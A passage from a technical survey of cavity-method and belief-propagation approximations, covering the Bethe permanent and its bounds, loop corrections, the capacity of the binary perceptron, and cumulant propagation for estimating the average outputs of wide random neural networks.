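Charles Newman and Daniel Stein proved in 1996 that Parisi's theory cannot be translated to an infinite lattice in the most direct way. The theory requires the distribution of overlaps to vary from sample to sample, but on an infinite lattice it must be the same for almost all samples. Their proof does not rule out more elaborate versions of replica symmetry breaking. Newman and Stein later showed that these can be tested at zero temperature by changing one coupling until a set of spins, called the critical droplet, flips. Replica symmetry breaking requires some critical droplets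 to have boundaries that contain a positive fraction of all the links in the lattice. *Absence of $\sigma$-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses* (2026) continues this approach.

*Chaos picture of spin glasses* (2026) proposes a compromise in which many states and high-energy droplets can both appear in averages over samples. None of this work has settled the dispute, which is about forty years old.

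### The permanent

For the permanent, by contrast, mathematicians know exactly how wrong the Bethe estimate can be. The permanent of an n × n matrix A is

$$\operatorname{per}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^n A_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

where σ runs over all ways to give n workers one job each. If Aᵢⱼ is 1 when worker i can do job j and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of complete assignments. The random assignment problem asked for the cheapest assignment, and the permanent adds up the weights of all of them.

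The determinant is the same sum with some signs changed, and is easy to compute. The permanent is as hard as the hardest counting problems. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it with a number of steps polynomial in n. (The proofs cover every number system of this kind except those in which 1 + 1 = 0.)

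The Bethe estimate, called the Bethe permanent, comes from an optimisation over tables P whose rows and columns each add up to 1:

$$\log\operatorname{Bethe}(A)=\max_P\sum_{i,j}\big[f(P_{ij})+P_{ij}\log A_{ij}\big],\qquad f(p)=(1-p)\log(1-p)-p\log p$$

Here Pᵢⱼ is the belief that worker i gets job j. The expression is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. *A Tight Analysis of Bethe Approximation for Permanent* (Anari and Rezaei, 2018) notes that this is one of the rare problems with loops on which BP is guaranteed to converge.

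For the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, every allowed table has p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other. The terms cancel for every p, so the estimate is e⁰ = 1, but there are two assignments. At p = 1/2, each of the two workers and two jobs has a choice with entropy log 2. The Bethe formula adds these four entropies, then subtracts log 2 for each of the four entries to avoid double counting, leaving zero. The true entropy is log 2, because a single choice determines the whole assignment. For a general matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), Narang and Perkins (2026) show in *Structural Corrections to the Bethe Approximation of the Permanent* that the estimate is the larger of ad and bc, whereas the permanent is their sum.

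Pascal Vontobel's *The Bethe Permanent of a Non-Negative Matrix* (2011) explains the error in another way. It takes M copies of the graph and reconnects corresponding edges at random between the copies. This leaves every neighbourhood unchanged, so BP computes the same messages, but short loops often merge into longer ones. The Bethe permanent is the limit, for large M, of the Mth root of the average permanent of these enlarged graphs. For the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, this average is M + 1. Its Mth root is 2 for one copy and 1.27 for ten, and it approaches the Bethe permanent, 1, as M grows.

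### A guarantee for every matrix

Leonid Gurvits used an inequality of Alexander Schrijver to prove that the Bethe permanent is never too high. Anari and Rezaei proved that it is too low by at most a factor of √2ⁿ:

$$\operatorname{Bethe}(A)\le\operatorname{per}(A)\le 2^{n/2}\operatorname{Bethe}(A)$$

Both bounds hold for every matrix without negative entries, whereas most guarantees for the cavity method cover only typical random instances. Neither bound can be improved, because the identity matrix attains the lower one and a matrix made of separate 2 × 2 blocks of ones attains the upper one. With ten such blocks, the estimate is 1 and the true permanent is 1,024.

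Most matrices are less extreme. The 10 × 10 matrix of ones has a permanent of 3,628,800, and the estimate of about 762,000 is too low by a factor of 4.8, compared with a worst possible factor of 32 at this size. The full matrix has many more short loops than the blocks do, but each loop matters less because each entry is used in only a tenth of the assignments.

Longer loops also improve the guarantee. Dong and Jain (2026) prove in *A deterministic $(1+\varepsilon)^n$ approximation for the permanent of a nonnegative matrix* that if the shortest loop has length at least g, the estimate is off by a factor of at most 2^(2n/g). For g = 4 this is √2ⁿ again, and for g = 20 it is only 2^(n/10). The worst case consists of separate loops of length g, each with two possible assignments that the estimate counts as one.

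The proof of the upper bound starts with the true probability Pᵢⱼ that worker i gets job j. Take the workers in random order, and give each an unused job with probability proportional to Pᵢⱼ. This procedure does not reproduce the true distribution of assignments, but the two can be compared. Anari (2026), in *Beyond the Bethe Approximation of the Permanent*, writes the comparison as an identity:

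$$\log\operatorname{per}(A)=\beta(P)+\sum_i g(P_i)-D$$

Here β is the expression whose maximum defines the Bethe permanent. D measures how far the procedure's distribution is from the true one, so D cannot be negative. The function g depends only on one worker's probabilities. Anari and Rezaei showed that g is at most (log 2)/2, using a computer search in exact arithmetic for the last cases. Since β(P) is at most log Bethe(A), the upper bound follows.

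As with the interpolation bounds for k-SAT, the proof does not use the independence assumption behind the formula. But the guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. For the same problem, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a random sampling method that, with high probability, reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

### Correcting for short loops

The oldest correction is the cluster variation method, which Ryoichi Kikuchi introduced in 1951. It keeps a joint probability table for each small cluster of variables, such as the four spins around a square, and requires the tables of overlapping clusters to give the same probabilities for the variables they share. As in the Bethe formula, it then subtracts whatever it has counted twice. With squares as clusters, the estimated critical temperature of the Ising model falls from 2.885 to 2.426 in two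 dimensions, reducing the error from 27% to 7%, and from 4.933 to 4.610 in three, reducing the error from 9% to 2%. The generalised BP of Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss does this calculation by passing messages between clusters.

The computation required grows quickly with cluster size. A table for four spins has 16 entries, but one for a 4 × 4 block has 65,536. No fixed cluster size corrects the shape of the transition, because correlations close to the critical temperature extend further than any cluster of that size.

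The loop series of Chertkov and Chernyak adds loops to the estimate one at a time. For the Ising model on a square lattice, starting from the BP solution with zero average spin, it gives

$$\frac{\log Z}{N}=\log 2+2\log\cosh\tfrac1T+t^4+2t^6+\tfrac92t^8+\cdots,\qquad t=\tanh\tfrac1T$$

The first two terms are the Bethe estimate. The t⁴ term comes from the squares, of which there is one per spin, and the t⁶ term from the two orientations of the 1 × 2 rectangle. At T = 2.885 the Bethe estimate of log Z is only 2% too low, but for 1,000 spins this makes Z too low by a factor of about 10⁷. Squares account for 77% of the shortfall in log Z, and squares and rectangles together account for 94%. At the true critical temperature these shares fall to 61% and 82%, because longer loops contribute more. Any finite sum of these terms is a smooth function of temperature, so it cannot show a transition.

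Alec Kirkley, George Cantwell and Mark Newman published a different method in 2021 for networks with many short loops. They enlarge each node's neighbourhood to include all the short loops through it, up to a chosen length, and sum over the states of the whole neighbourhood when updating a message. The method still treats messages from outside the neighbourhood as independent, but only loops longer than the chosen length can connect them. It gave much better results than ordinary BP for the Ising model on real and artificial networks. The sum grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood, so they estimate it by random sampling when the neighbourhood is large.

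For permanents, the structure of the worst case shows how to correct the estimate. In Anari's identity, the Bethe estimate can be too low by nearly √2ⁿ only if almost every g(Pᵢ) is close to its maximum and D is small. The first condition means that most workers have two likely jobs, each with probability near 1/2. The second rules out most arrangements of these choices in long loops. The matrix must therefore consist mostly of nearly separate 2 × 2 blocks. Narang and Perkins search for such blocks and multiply the estimate by a correction for each one. Anari treats selected pairs of workers jointly. Both methods replace √2 with a slightly smaller constant and still run in time polynomial in n.

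Two further papers, both from September 2026, avoid the problem by also counting incomplete assignments. In a complete assignment, one worker's choice can force others all the way round a loop. If some workers may stay unemployed, these chains tend to break, so distant choices have less influence. If every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix of ones is given weight w, the total weight of all assignments, complete or not, is 1 + 4w + 2w². Dividing by w², the weight of a complete assignment, gives 2.41 for w = 10 and 2.04 for w = 100, compared with the true value of 2.

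For larger matrices, one has to choose the weights carefully and estimate the total. Dong and Jain estimate it to within a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ, for any fixed ε above zero. GPT 6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proved the first version of their theorem after they gave it an unpublished draft. In Kudria, Luo and Majid's *Subexponential Approximation of the Permanent in Deterministic Polynomial Time* (2026), the error per worker shrinks to zero as n grows. They limit the total weight at each worker and job to Λ, which keeps the influence of distant choices small enough to compute the sum by a recursion similar to BP. The error in the logarithm of the permanent is then at most of order n/√Λ, but the running time grows roughly as e^(√Λ), so halving the error approximately squares the time.

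## The perceptron: a one-layer network

A perceptron is a model of a single neuron. It multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Suppose we draw m = αn random input vectors, called patterns, and toss a coin to choose the label the perceptron should give each one. Each pattern rules out half of all weight settings, so finding weights that get every label right is a random constraint problem like k-SAT, except that every constraint involves every variable. The capacity is the value of α at which solutions stop existing.

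The cavity method correctly gives a capacity of 2 when the weights can be any real numbers. For weights restricted to +1 or −1, the first estimate was 1.27, which is impossible. A better interpretation of the same formula gives 0.833, which a computer-assisted proof confirmed in July 2026. The theory also describes typical solutions correctly, but training algorithms find atypical ones.

### Real-valued weights

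Thomas Cover found the capacity for real-valued weights in 1965 by counting, as Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. Each pattern divides the space of weight vectors in two with a flat surface through the origin, and its label determines which side the weights must be on. The m surfaces cut the space into regions, one for each set of labels that the perceptron can produce. With two weights and three patterns, for example, three lines cut the plane into six sectors, so the perceptron can produce six of the eight possible sets of labels.

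The fraction of label sets for m patterns that n weights can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than n heads in m − 1 coin tosses. This fraction is exactly one half when m = 2n. With 1,000 weights, it is 99% for 1,900 patterns and 1.5% for 2,100, so for large n the capacity is 2 patterns per weight.

Elizabeth Gardner obtained the same value by the replica method in the late 1980s, and Mézard soon derived her formulas by the cavity method. (*Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) gives a shorter cavity derivation.) Scale every weight vector w to length √n, and let q be the overlap w·w′/n between two random solutions. Now add a pattern g with standard Gaussian entries, and reverse its sign if its label is −1, so that w·g must be positive. If the weights are nearly independent across solutions, the sum w·g/√n has a Gaussian distribution over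 solutions, with variance 1 − q. Its mean is √q z, where z is a standard Gaussian number that depends on the pattern. The new pattern therefore keeps a fraction

$$\Phi\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\;z\Big)$$

of the solutions, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x.

As patterns accumulate, the region of solutions shrinks and q approaches 1. Adding a pattern with positive z then leaves almost all the solutions, but adding one with negative z leaves only a fraction of about e^(−z²/(2(1−q))). Averaged over z, the patterns contribute −α/(4(1−q)) per weight to the logarithm of the remaining volume. The sphere contributes 1/(2(1−q)), so the two terms cancel at α = 2.

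One can also require each sum w·g/√n to be at least some margin κ. For κ = 1, Gardner's formula gives a capacity of 0.52. Mathematicians have proved the formula for every κ ≥ 0, as Huang (2024) notes in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*. The proofs use convexity. If two weight vectors satisfy all the constraints, every vector between them does too, so the solutions cannot split into clusters. For negative margins, the scaled problem is not convex, and Aronow and Lopatto (2026) find full replica symmetry breaking.

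### Weights of +1 or −1

With n weights of ±1 there are 2ⁿ settings, and each pattern is compatible with half of them on average. The average number of solutions for m patterns is therefore 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. For any fixed ratio m/n above 1, this average tends to zero as n grows, so the capacity cannot exceed 1.

Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, derive the replica symmetric formula by adding one weight and α patterns to a large system:

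$$\frac{\log Z}{n}\to E\big[\log 2\cosh(\sqrt r\,z)\big]-\tfrac12 r(1-q)+\alpha\,E\Big[\log\Phi\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\;z\Big)\Big]$$

Here Z is the number of solutions and r is the variance of the field that the patterns exert on a new weight. The first term comes from the new weight, the last from the new patterns, and the middle one corrects for double counting. The values of q and r are those that make the formula stationary.

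For real-valued weights, the capacity is the density at which q reaches 1. Applying the same rule to ±1 weights gives 4/π, or about 1.27, which is also the zero-margin value of the replica symmetric formula in *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025). But the rule may not give the true capacity for ±1 weights, because their solutions are separate points that can run out while still far apart, rather than a region that can shrink gradually to a point, as with real-valued weights.

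In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard looked instead for the density at which the formula predicts only one solution. This happens at α = 0.833, where q is only 0.564, so two typical solutions still differ in 22% of their weights. At higher densities the formula gives a negative entropy, as it does for the SK model at low temperature. Their calculation with one-step replica symmetry breaking suggested that each cluster contains very few solutions, so counting clusters is nearly the same as counting solutions. If so, the simple formula can remain correct until the count reaches one. In random linear equations, by contrast, the last clusters are still large when they disappear, so the estimated count is still far above one at that density.

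Rare cases again inflate the average number of solutions. Here, they are sets of patterns that happen to lean in a common direction. This matters because, as Gong and Li explain, a weight vector can be a solution only if the patterns lean slightly towards it. Near capacity, adding a pattern typically leaves only about 34% of the solutions.

### Proving the capacity

In the late 1990s Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and separately Michel Talagrand, proved that the capacity lies between a small positive number and a number slightly below 1. Moment calculations could not tighten these bounds much, because the average of the solutions lies far from zero and changes with the set of patterns.

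Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, used approximate message passing (AMP) to locate this centre. They applied the second moment method to the number of solutions that have a prescribed relation to the first few rounds of AMP's output. This showed that solutions exist with positive probability below 0.833, and later theorems on the sharpness of the transition raise the probability to nearly 1. But the proof assumed that a function of one variable, the growth rate of the number of pairs of solutions at each overlap, is negative except at two known points. Ding and Sun had checked this only with ordinary numerical integration, which does not control rounding errors.

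An upper bound is harder because it must rule out all solutions, including those outside the chosen slice. Huang chose a possible centre first, then drew patterns at random from those for which this centre satisfies the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations. These equations are linear in the patterns, so the patterns remain Gaussian and the average number of solutions is easy to calculate. Huang proved that an event that is very unlikely for such patterns is also unlikely for ordinary ones, mainly by showing that the TAP equations usually have only one solution of the expected form. Above 0.833 the average number of solutions tends to zero, provided that a function of two variables is nowhere positive. Huang supported this condition with numerical plots but did not prove it.

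Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both conditions with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range certain to contain it. Huang's condition was difficult to prove because its two variables range over an infinite plane and the function is exactly zero at its maximum, where no rounding error is tolerable. A change of variables maps the plane into a bounded region, which the program divides into thousands of small cells. Near the maximum, the program verifies that an upper bound on the function curves downwards along every line from that point. The proof also confirms that the capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

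Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex did most of this work in long unattended sessions. They found and corrected some wrong constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's argument. Independent checks also caught two errors in the programs the AI systems had written, including a wrong sign. Interval arithmetic could not have revealed these errors, because it guarantees only that the formulas are calculated correctly, not that they are the right formulas.

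According to *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (Chen and Mourrat, 2026), two OpenAI papers from September 2026 go further by giving formulas for log Z per weight at every density and temperature, one for ±1 weights and one for real-valued weights. "Temperature" here means that wrongly labelled patterns incur a penalty instead of being forbidden. Like Parisi's formula for the SK model, these formulas do not assume replica symmetry.

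### Learning from a teacher

When the labels are random, the learner can only memorize them. Suppose instead that another perceptron, the teacher, generates the labels using hidden ±1 weights chosen by coin tosses. The learner sees the patterns and labels and tries to recover the teacher's weights. Those weights are always a solution, so the question is how many examples it takes to rule out all the others.

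Each label carries at most one bit of information, so at least n examples are necessary. If a candidate's weight vector is at an angle θ to the teacher's, the two agree on a random pattern with probability 1 − θ/π. The average number of other solutions therefore tends to zero above 1.448 examples per weight, which gives an upper bound on the number needed. The replica symmetric formula gives a value of about 1.249 for the true threshold.

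Independence is easier to justify here if the learner knows how the teacher was chosen. Every solution is then equally likely to be the teacher, so the overlap between a random solution and the teacher has the same distribution as the overlap between two random solutions. If this overlap is 1/2, a random solution is at 60 degrees to the teacher and mislabels a third of new patterns, while the average of all solutions is at 45 degrees and mislabels a quarter.

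Now suppose we reveal randomly chosen teacher weights one at a time. The uncertainty about any other weight starts at no more than one bit and, on average, can only fall. Over the first 1,000 revelations, the average revelation therefore removes at most 1/1,000 of a bit, so two randomly chosen weights are nearly independent given the data and the weights already revealed. In a large network, revealing 1,000 weights hardly changes the total count of solutions.

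The system with hints is as easy to analyse as the original because the teacher's weights are coin tosses made before the patterns are labelled. In a problem without a teacher, one could reveal parts of a random solution instead, and the same argument would apply, but those values would depend on all the constraints in a complicated way, much as the choices made by survey propagation do.

Jean Barbier, Florent Krzakala and colleagues proved the replica symmetric formula for a broad class of such problems in *Optimal errors and phase transitions in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019). Their result gives the lowest error that any learner can achieve, however much computing time it uses. For a teacher with ±1 weights, this error drops abruptly to zero at 1.249 examples per weight, but AMP needs 1.493 examples per weight to reach zero error. With 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples,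 only the teacher fits the data, but AMP settles on a vector that only partly agrees with the teacher.

The gap arises because the equations for q and r have more than one solution in this range. The proved formula uses the solution with q = 1 because it gives the largest log Z. AMP starts with no information about the teacher and stops at a solution with smaller q. A system of random linear equations is a more extreme example, because BP cannot find its hidden solution at any fixed density without being given some information about it. When the teacher has Gaussian weights, there is no gap and AMP reaches the optimal error.

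Physicists have since extended the theory to networks with several layers. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), by Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli and colleagues, considers layers about as wide as the input and a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. The learner again knows the teacher's architecture and the distribution its weights were drawn from. With enough data, the best possible learner begins to match the teacher's individual neurons, starting in the layers nearest the input. Training algorithms often get stuck in worse solutions that the theory also predicts. These results come from the replica method and have not yet been proved.

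### Isolated solutions and dense regions

Krauth and Mézard's picture of tiny, widely separated clusters is also correct for ±1 weights. Gong and Li proved that for every α > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that almost every solution differs from every other solution in more than δn weights. Physicists had predicted this isolation, which seemed to imply that solutions would be very hard to find.

The reason is that flipping one weight changes the sum w·g for every pattern by an amount of order 1. These sums are of order √n, so about √n of the patterns have sums close enough to zero for one flip to change their labels. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns, a flip typically changes the labels of 30 or more patterns, and the chance that it changes none is about 10⁻¹³ or less. Flipping k weights leaves a solution intact with probability about e^(−c√(nk)) for some constant c, which is small enough to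 offset the number of ways to choose k weights as long as k/n is small. The hard part of the proof is showing that the same estimate holds for a typical solution of a typical set of patterns. Gong and Li did this without needing to know how many solutions there are, using the fact that each new pattern can only remove solutions.

*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares the landscape to a golf course, where a search gets no indication that a hole is near. Monte Carlo searches get stuck in this landscape, but several simple learning rules find solutions quickly.

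Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and co-workers found an explanation in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015). Besides the isolated solutions, there are rare regions packed with solutions, and these are the ones that the learning rules reach. To find such regions, they changed how the replica calculation weights solutions. Let N(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from a solution w in a fraction d of the weights. The modified partition function is

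$$\sum_{w} N(w,d)^{\,y}$$

where the sum runs over all solutions. At y = 0 every solution counts equally, and a larger y gives more weight to solutions with many neighbours. The logarithm of N(w, d) divided by n is called the local entropy. Around a typical solution there are no others at small d, but for large y the calculation finds exponentially many at every density below capacity.

Zecchina and Perrupato report that this calculation becomes inconsistent above a density of about 0.77. They interpret this as the point where the densest regions break into separate pieces, and conjecture that even good algorithms fail beyond it. The table compares the thresholds for ±1 weights with random labels and with a teacher.

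| | Random labels | Labels from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Densest regions break up (conjecture) | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| Solutions other than the teacher run out | 0.833 | 1.249 |
| Average number of such solutions falls to zero | 1 | 1.448 |
| AMP recovers the teacher | – | 1.493 |

Part of this picture has now been proved. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly showed that at low densities a connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole space of weight settings, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Gong and Li combined their own theorem with an earlier one about stable algorithms to show that, at every density, any stable algorithm that usually finds a solution almost always finds one of the rare ones that are not isolated. A stable algorithm's output changes only slightly when the patterns change slightly. Roughly speaking, a small change to the patterns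 would destroy an isolated solution, and the algorithm would then have to jump to a distant one.

A correct estimate for the typical solution therefore describes the trained one badly. It implies that changing any small set of weights will misclassify some training pattern, while a solution in a dense region has many neighbours that classify every pattern correctly. When a teacher supplies the labels, the estimate also overstates the error on new patterns, since solutions in dense regions generalise better than typical ones, as Baldassi and co-workers found. The mismatch arises because the calculation weights all solutions equally and training does not, rather than from a failure of the independence assumption. Correcting the weighting requires knowing something about which solutions the training algorithm tends to find, and the constraints alone do not determine this.

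Dense regions seem to form around solutions that get every label right by a large margin. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) reports such regions in a variant where each sum must lie between −κ and κ. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports both isolated solutions and dense regions when the weights can take more than two values.

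Dense regions of solutions also appear in a wider network that Zecchina and Perrupato describe. Its first layer has fixed random weights and produces N features, and training adjusts only the N weights of ±1 in the second layer. The labels come from a teacher perceptron that acts directly on the inputs. If N grows while the number of examples stays fixed, at first no choice of weights fits the data. Then solutions appear, but the dense regions are disconnected, and none of the algorithms tested could fit the data. With still more features, the dense regions merge into a large connected one, and the algorithms succeed. Even then, most solutions are isolated and generalise poorly.

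## Wide random networks with many layers

The perceptron problems were about which weights fit a set of labels. We can also fix the weights and estimate the network's average output over random inputs. If the network is wide and its weights are random, treating the neurons in each layer as independent gives a reasonable first estimate. In May 2026, researchers at ARC showed how to correct this estimate in stages. For wide networks with a few layers, the corrected estimate is much more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, but this advantage disappears as layers are added.

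*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, as a perceptron does, but then applies an activation function instead of taking the sign. The default is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network has L hidden layers of n neurons each, and its n outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the average of each output over the inputs, given the weights.

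If we also averaged over the weights, the average would be 0, because flipping the signs of the last layer's weights flips the sign of the output. But in a particular network with a single hidden layer, an output's average is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, so an estimator has to use the actual weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network has random weights before training.

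### Infinitely wide layers

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's sum is exactly Gaussian, because it is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up n ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian. But if they are nearly independent, the central limit theorem makes their sum nearly Gaussian, so only its mean μ and standard deviation σ matter. The average output of a ReLU is then

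$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. A similar formula gives the variance. The means and variances in one layer determine those in the next, and so on to the output. Wu and colleagues call this mean propagation.

Mean propagation averages over inputs to a network with fixed weights. Most of the large literature on infinitely wide networks, such as Radford Neal's work in the 1990s, instead averages over the weights for a fixed input, so its results describe a whole family of networks.

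When the width is finite, neurons in the same layer are not quite independent, because they receive the same inputs. For the same reason, the two AND gates in the small circuit from the first section agreed more often than independent gates would. In a random network, the covariance between two neurons is typically about 1/√n in size, with a random sign. For n = 256 this is only 0.06, but there are 32,640 pairs of neurons, and all of them affect each neuron in the next layer. Together, these covariances change the variance of that neuron's sum by an amount also of order 1/√n.

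### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe how groups of variables are related. The first cumulant κ[X] is the mean, and the second cumulant κ[X, Y] is the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Setting a covariance to zero is exactly the presumption of independence. The third cumulant is whatever remains of E[XYZ] after accounting for the means and covariances:

$$E[XYZ]=\kappa[X]\kappa[Y]\kappa[Z]+\kappa[X]\kappa[Y,Z]+\kappa[Y]\kappa[X,Z]+\kappa[Z]\kappa[X,Y]+\kappa[X,Y,Z]$$

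Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one term for each way to divide the variables into groups. Suppose X and Y are independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and Z = XY. Any two of the three variables are independent, so every covariance is 0, but their third cumulant is 1. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants of order three or more are zero.

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in their 2022 paper, for circuits that add and multiply. The version for neural networks tracks all cumulants up to some order K, and alternates between two steps. The first passes the cumulants through the weights, which is exact. If Zᵢ is the sum computed by neuron i and the X's are the outputs of the previous layer, then

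$$\kappa[Z_i,Z_j]=\sum_{k,l}W_{ik}W_{jl}\,\kappa[X_k,X_l]$$

and a third cumulant needs three weights in each term instead of two. The second step passes the cumulants through the activation function. This requires an approximation, which uses Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian distribution.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose their sums Z₁ and Z₂ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ = 0.6. Their outputs, X₁ and X₂, each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. For the ReLU, the Hermite expansion gives

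$$\operatorname{Cov}[X_1,X_2]=\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\cdots$$

which is 0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.180. Now let a neuron in the next layer output the ReLU of X₁ − X₂. The exact average of this output is 0.178. The estimates below treat X₁ − X₂ as Gaussian, except for the one that includes its fourth cumulant. (Its third cumulant is zero by symmetry.)

| What the estimate includes | Variance of X₁ − X₂ | Average output |
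|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| First term of the covariance | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Whole covariance | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| Fourth cumulant | 0.322 | 0.206 |
| Exact value | 0.322 | 0.178 |

The estimate improves at each step but is still 16% too high at the end, because X₁ − X₂ is far from Gaussian. It is exactly 0 whenever both neurons are off, which happens 35% of the time. In a wide network, a neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so the total is much closer to Gaussian.

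Higher cumulants also shrink faster as the width n grows. A typical cumulant of order r in a random network has size about n^(−(r−1)/2), so for n = 256 a third-order cumulant is about 0.004. Dropping all cumulants above order K should therefore leave a squared error of about 1/n^K.

Wu and colleagues found that this works only with two adjustments. The first is for cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. A variance, for example, is the covariance of a neuron with itself, so ρ = 1. The first term of the expansion then gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this error does not shrink with width. They therefore calculate variances directly and treat repeated neurons in higher cumulants similarly. The second adjustment is needed when K is odd. Cumulants of the next order in which every neuron appears an even number of times are unusually large, so the algorithm also tracks a single number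 that summarises them, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

### Cost and accuracy

One can estimate the average by running N random inputs through the network and averaging the outputs. The squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, and each run takes about n² operations per layer, so a squared error of 1/n³ takes about n⁵ operations. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 achieves the same error in about n⁴ operations, the number needed to multiply a table of n³ cumulants by the weights. Wu and colleagues also found a compressed form of this table, which they call factorized, that has only about n² entries and reduces the number of operations to n³.

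The advantage is smaller for errors between two powers of n, because K must be a whole number. An error slightly below 1/n² already requires K = 3, while sampling reaches it in time of only about n⁴. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any target squared error ε² of order 1/n² or less, the factorized algorithm takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires ε to be at least some fixed power of 1/n and treats the number of layers as a constant. It also requires a polynomial activation function, though Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to the ReLU. In the theorem, the squared error is averaged over random weights.

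Their experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran the algorithm with K from 1 to 4 on five random networks of each size, and compared its estimates with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256, the factorized versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling was better than the algorithm at K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

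The algorithm performed poorly on narrow networks, and raising K sometimes increased the error, especially in deep ones. These comparisons also count operations rather than time. In running time, the algorithm was often slower than sampling, though not with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to inefficient code.

### Rare events

For small enough probabilities, sampling is worse than always guessing 0. If an event has probability 1/(100N), a set of N samples will usually miss it, but about one set in a hundred will include it, and the estimate from that set will be 100 times too high.

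To test their method on such events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. With K = 3, the method took about as many operations as 5,695 samples. For probabilities near two in a million, a hundred times smaller than those samples could detect, its relative error was under 30%. The method still beat the alternatives at probabilities almost a hundred times smaller still, but below that it did little better than guessing 0.

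One alternative used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of the neuron's sum, then calculated the probability that a Gaussian variable with this mean and variance exceeds 3. This did worse, mainly because it ignored the third cumulant, which measures asymmetry. A small asymmetry that hardly changes a distribution's average can greatly change the probability of an extreme value. Estimating the third cumulant by sampling helped, though less than calculating it from the weights.

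Wu and colleagues also used their cumulant estimate to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, by gradient descent on the estimated average error. Training on random samples with the same amount of computation worked slightly better. They suggest two reasons. The estimate's guarantees apply only to random weights, and the weights are no longer random after some training. Also, the errors from random samples partly cancel from one training step to the next, while the estimate's errors are systematic and can accumulate.

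### More layers

Depth does not make sampling less accurate. But for cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is proportional to (L/n)^K, and their experiments at width 256 roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply the squared error by eight. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites others to improve them in a contest with cash prizes.

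The first main round used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports measurements of this decline. One entrant found that ARC's third-order method beat sampling by a factor of 46 with four layers but by only 1.3 with 32. The entrant's explanation was that an error in a layer's estimated mean passes to the next layer at nearly full strength, so the errors from all 32 layers add up. In random 2-SAT, by contrast, each step multiplied a disturbance by less than 1 on average, so distant errors did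 not matter.

The cumulants could still help a sampler. If the average of a quantity in the middle of the network is nearly known, the sampler can measure how far its random inputs overshot that average and adjust the estimated output to match. This reduced the error of one entry by a factor of 2.4. The most successful teams published nothing about their methods, so the survey may leave out the best techniques.

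### The matching sampling principle

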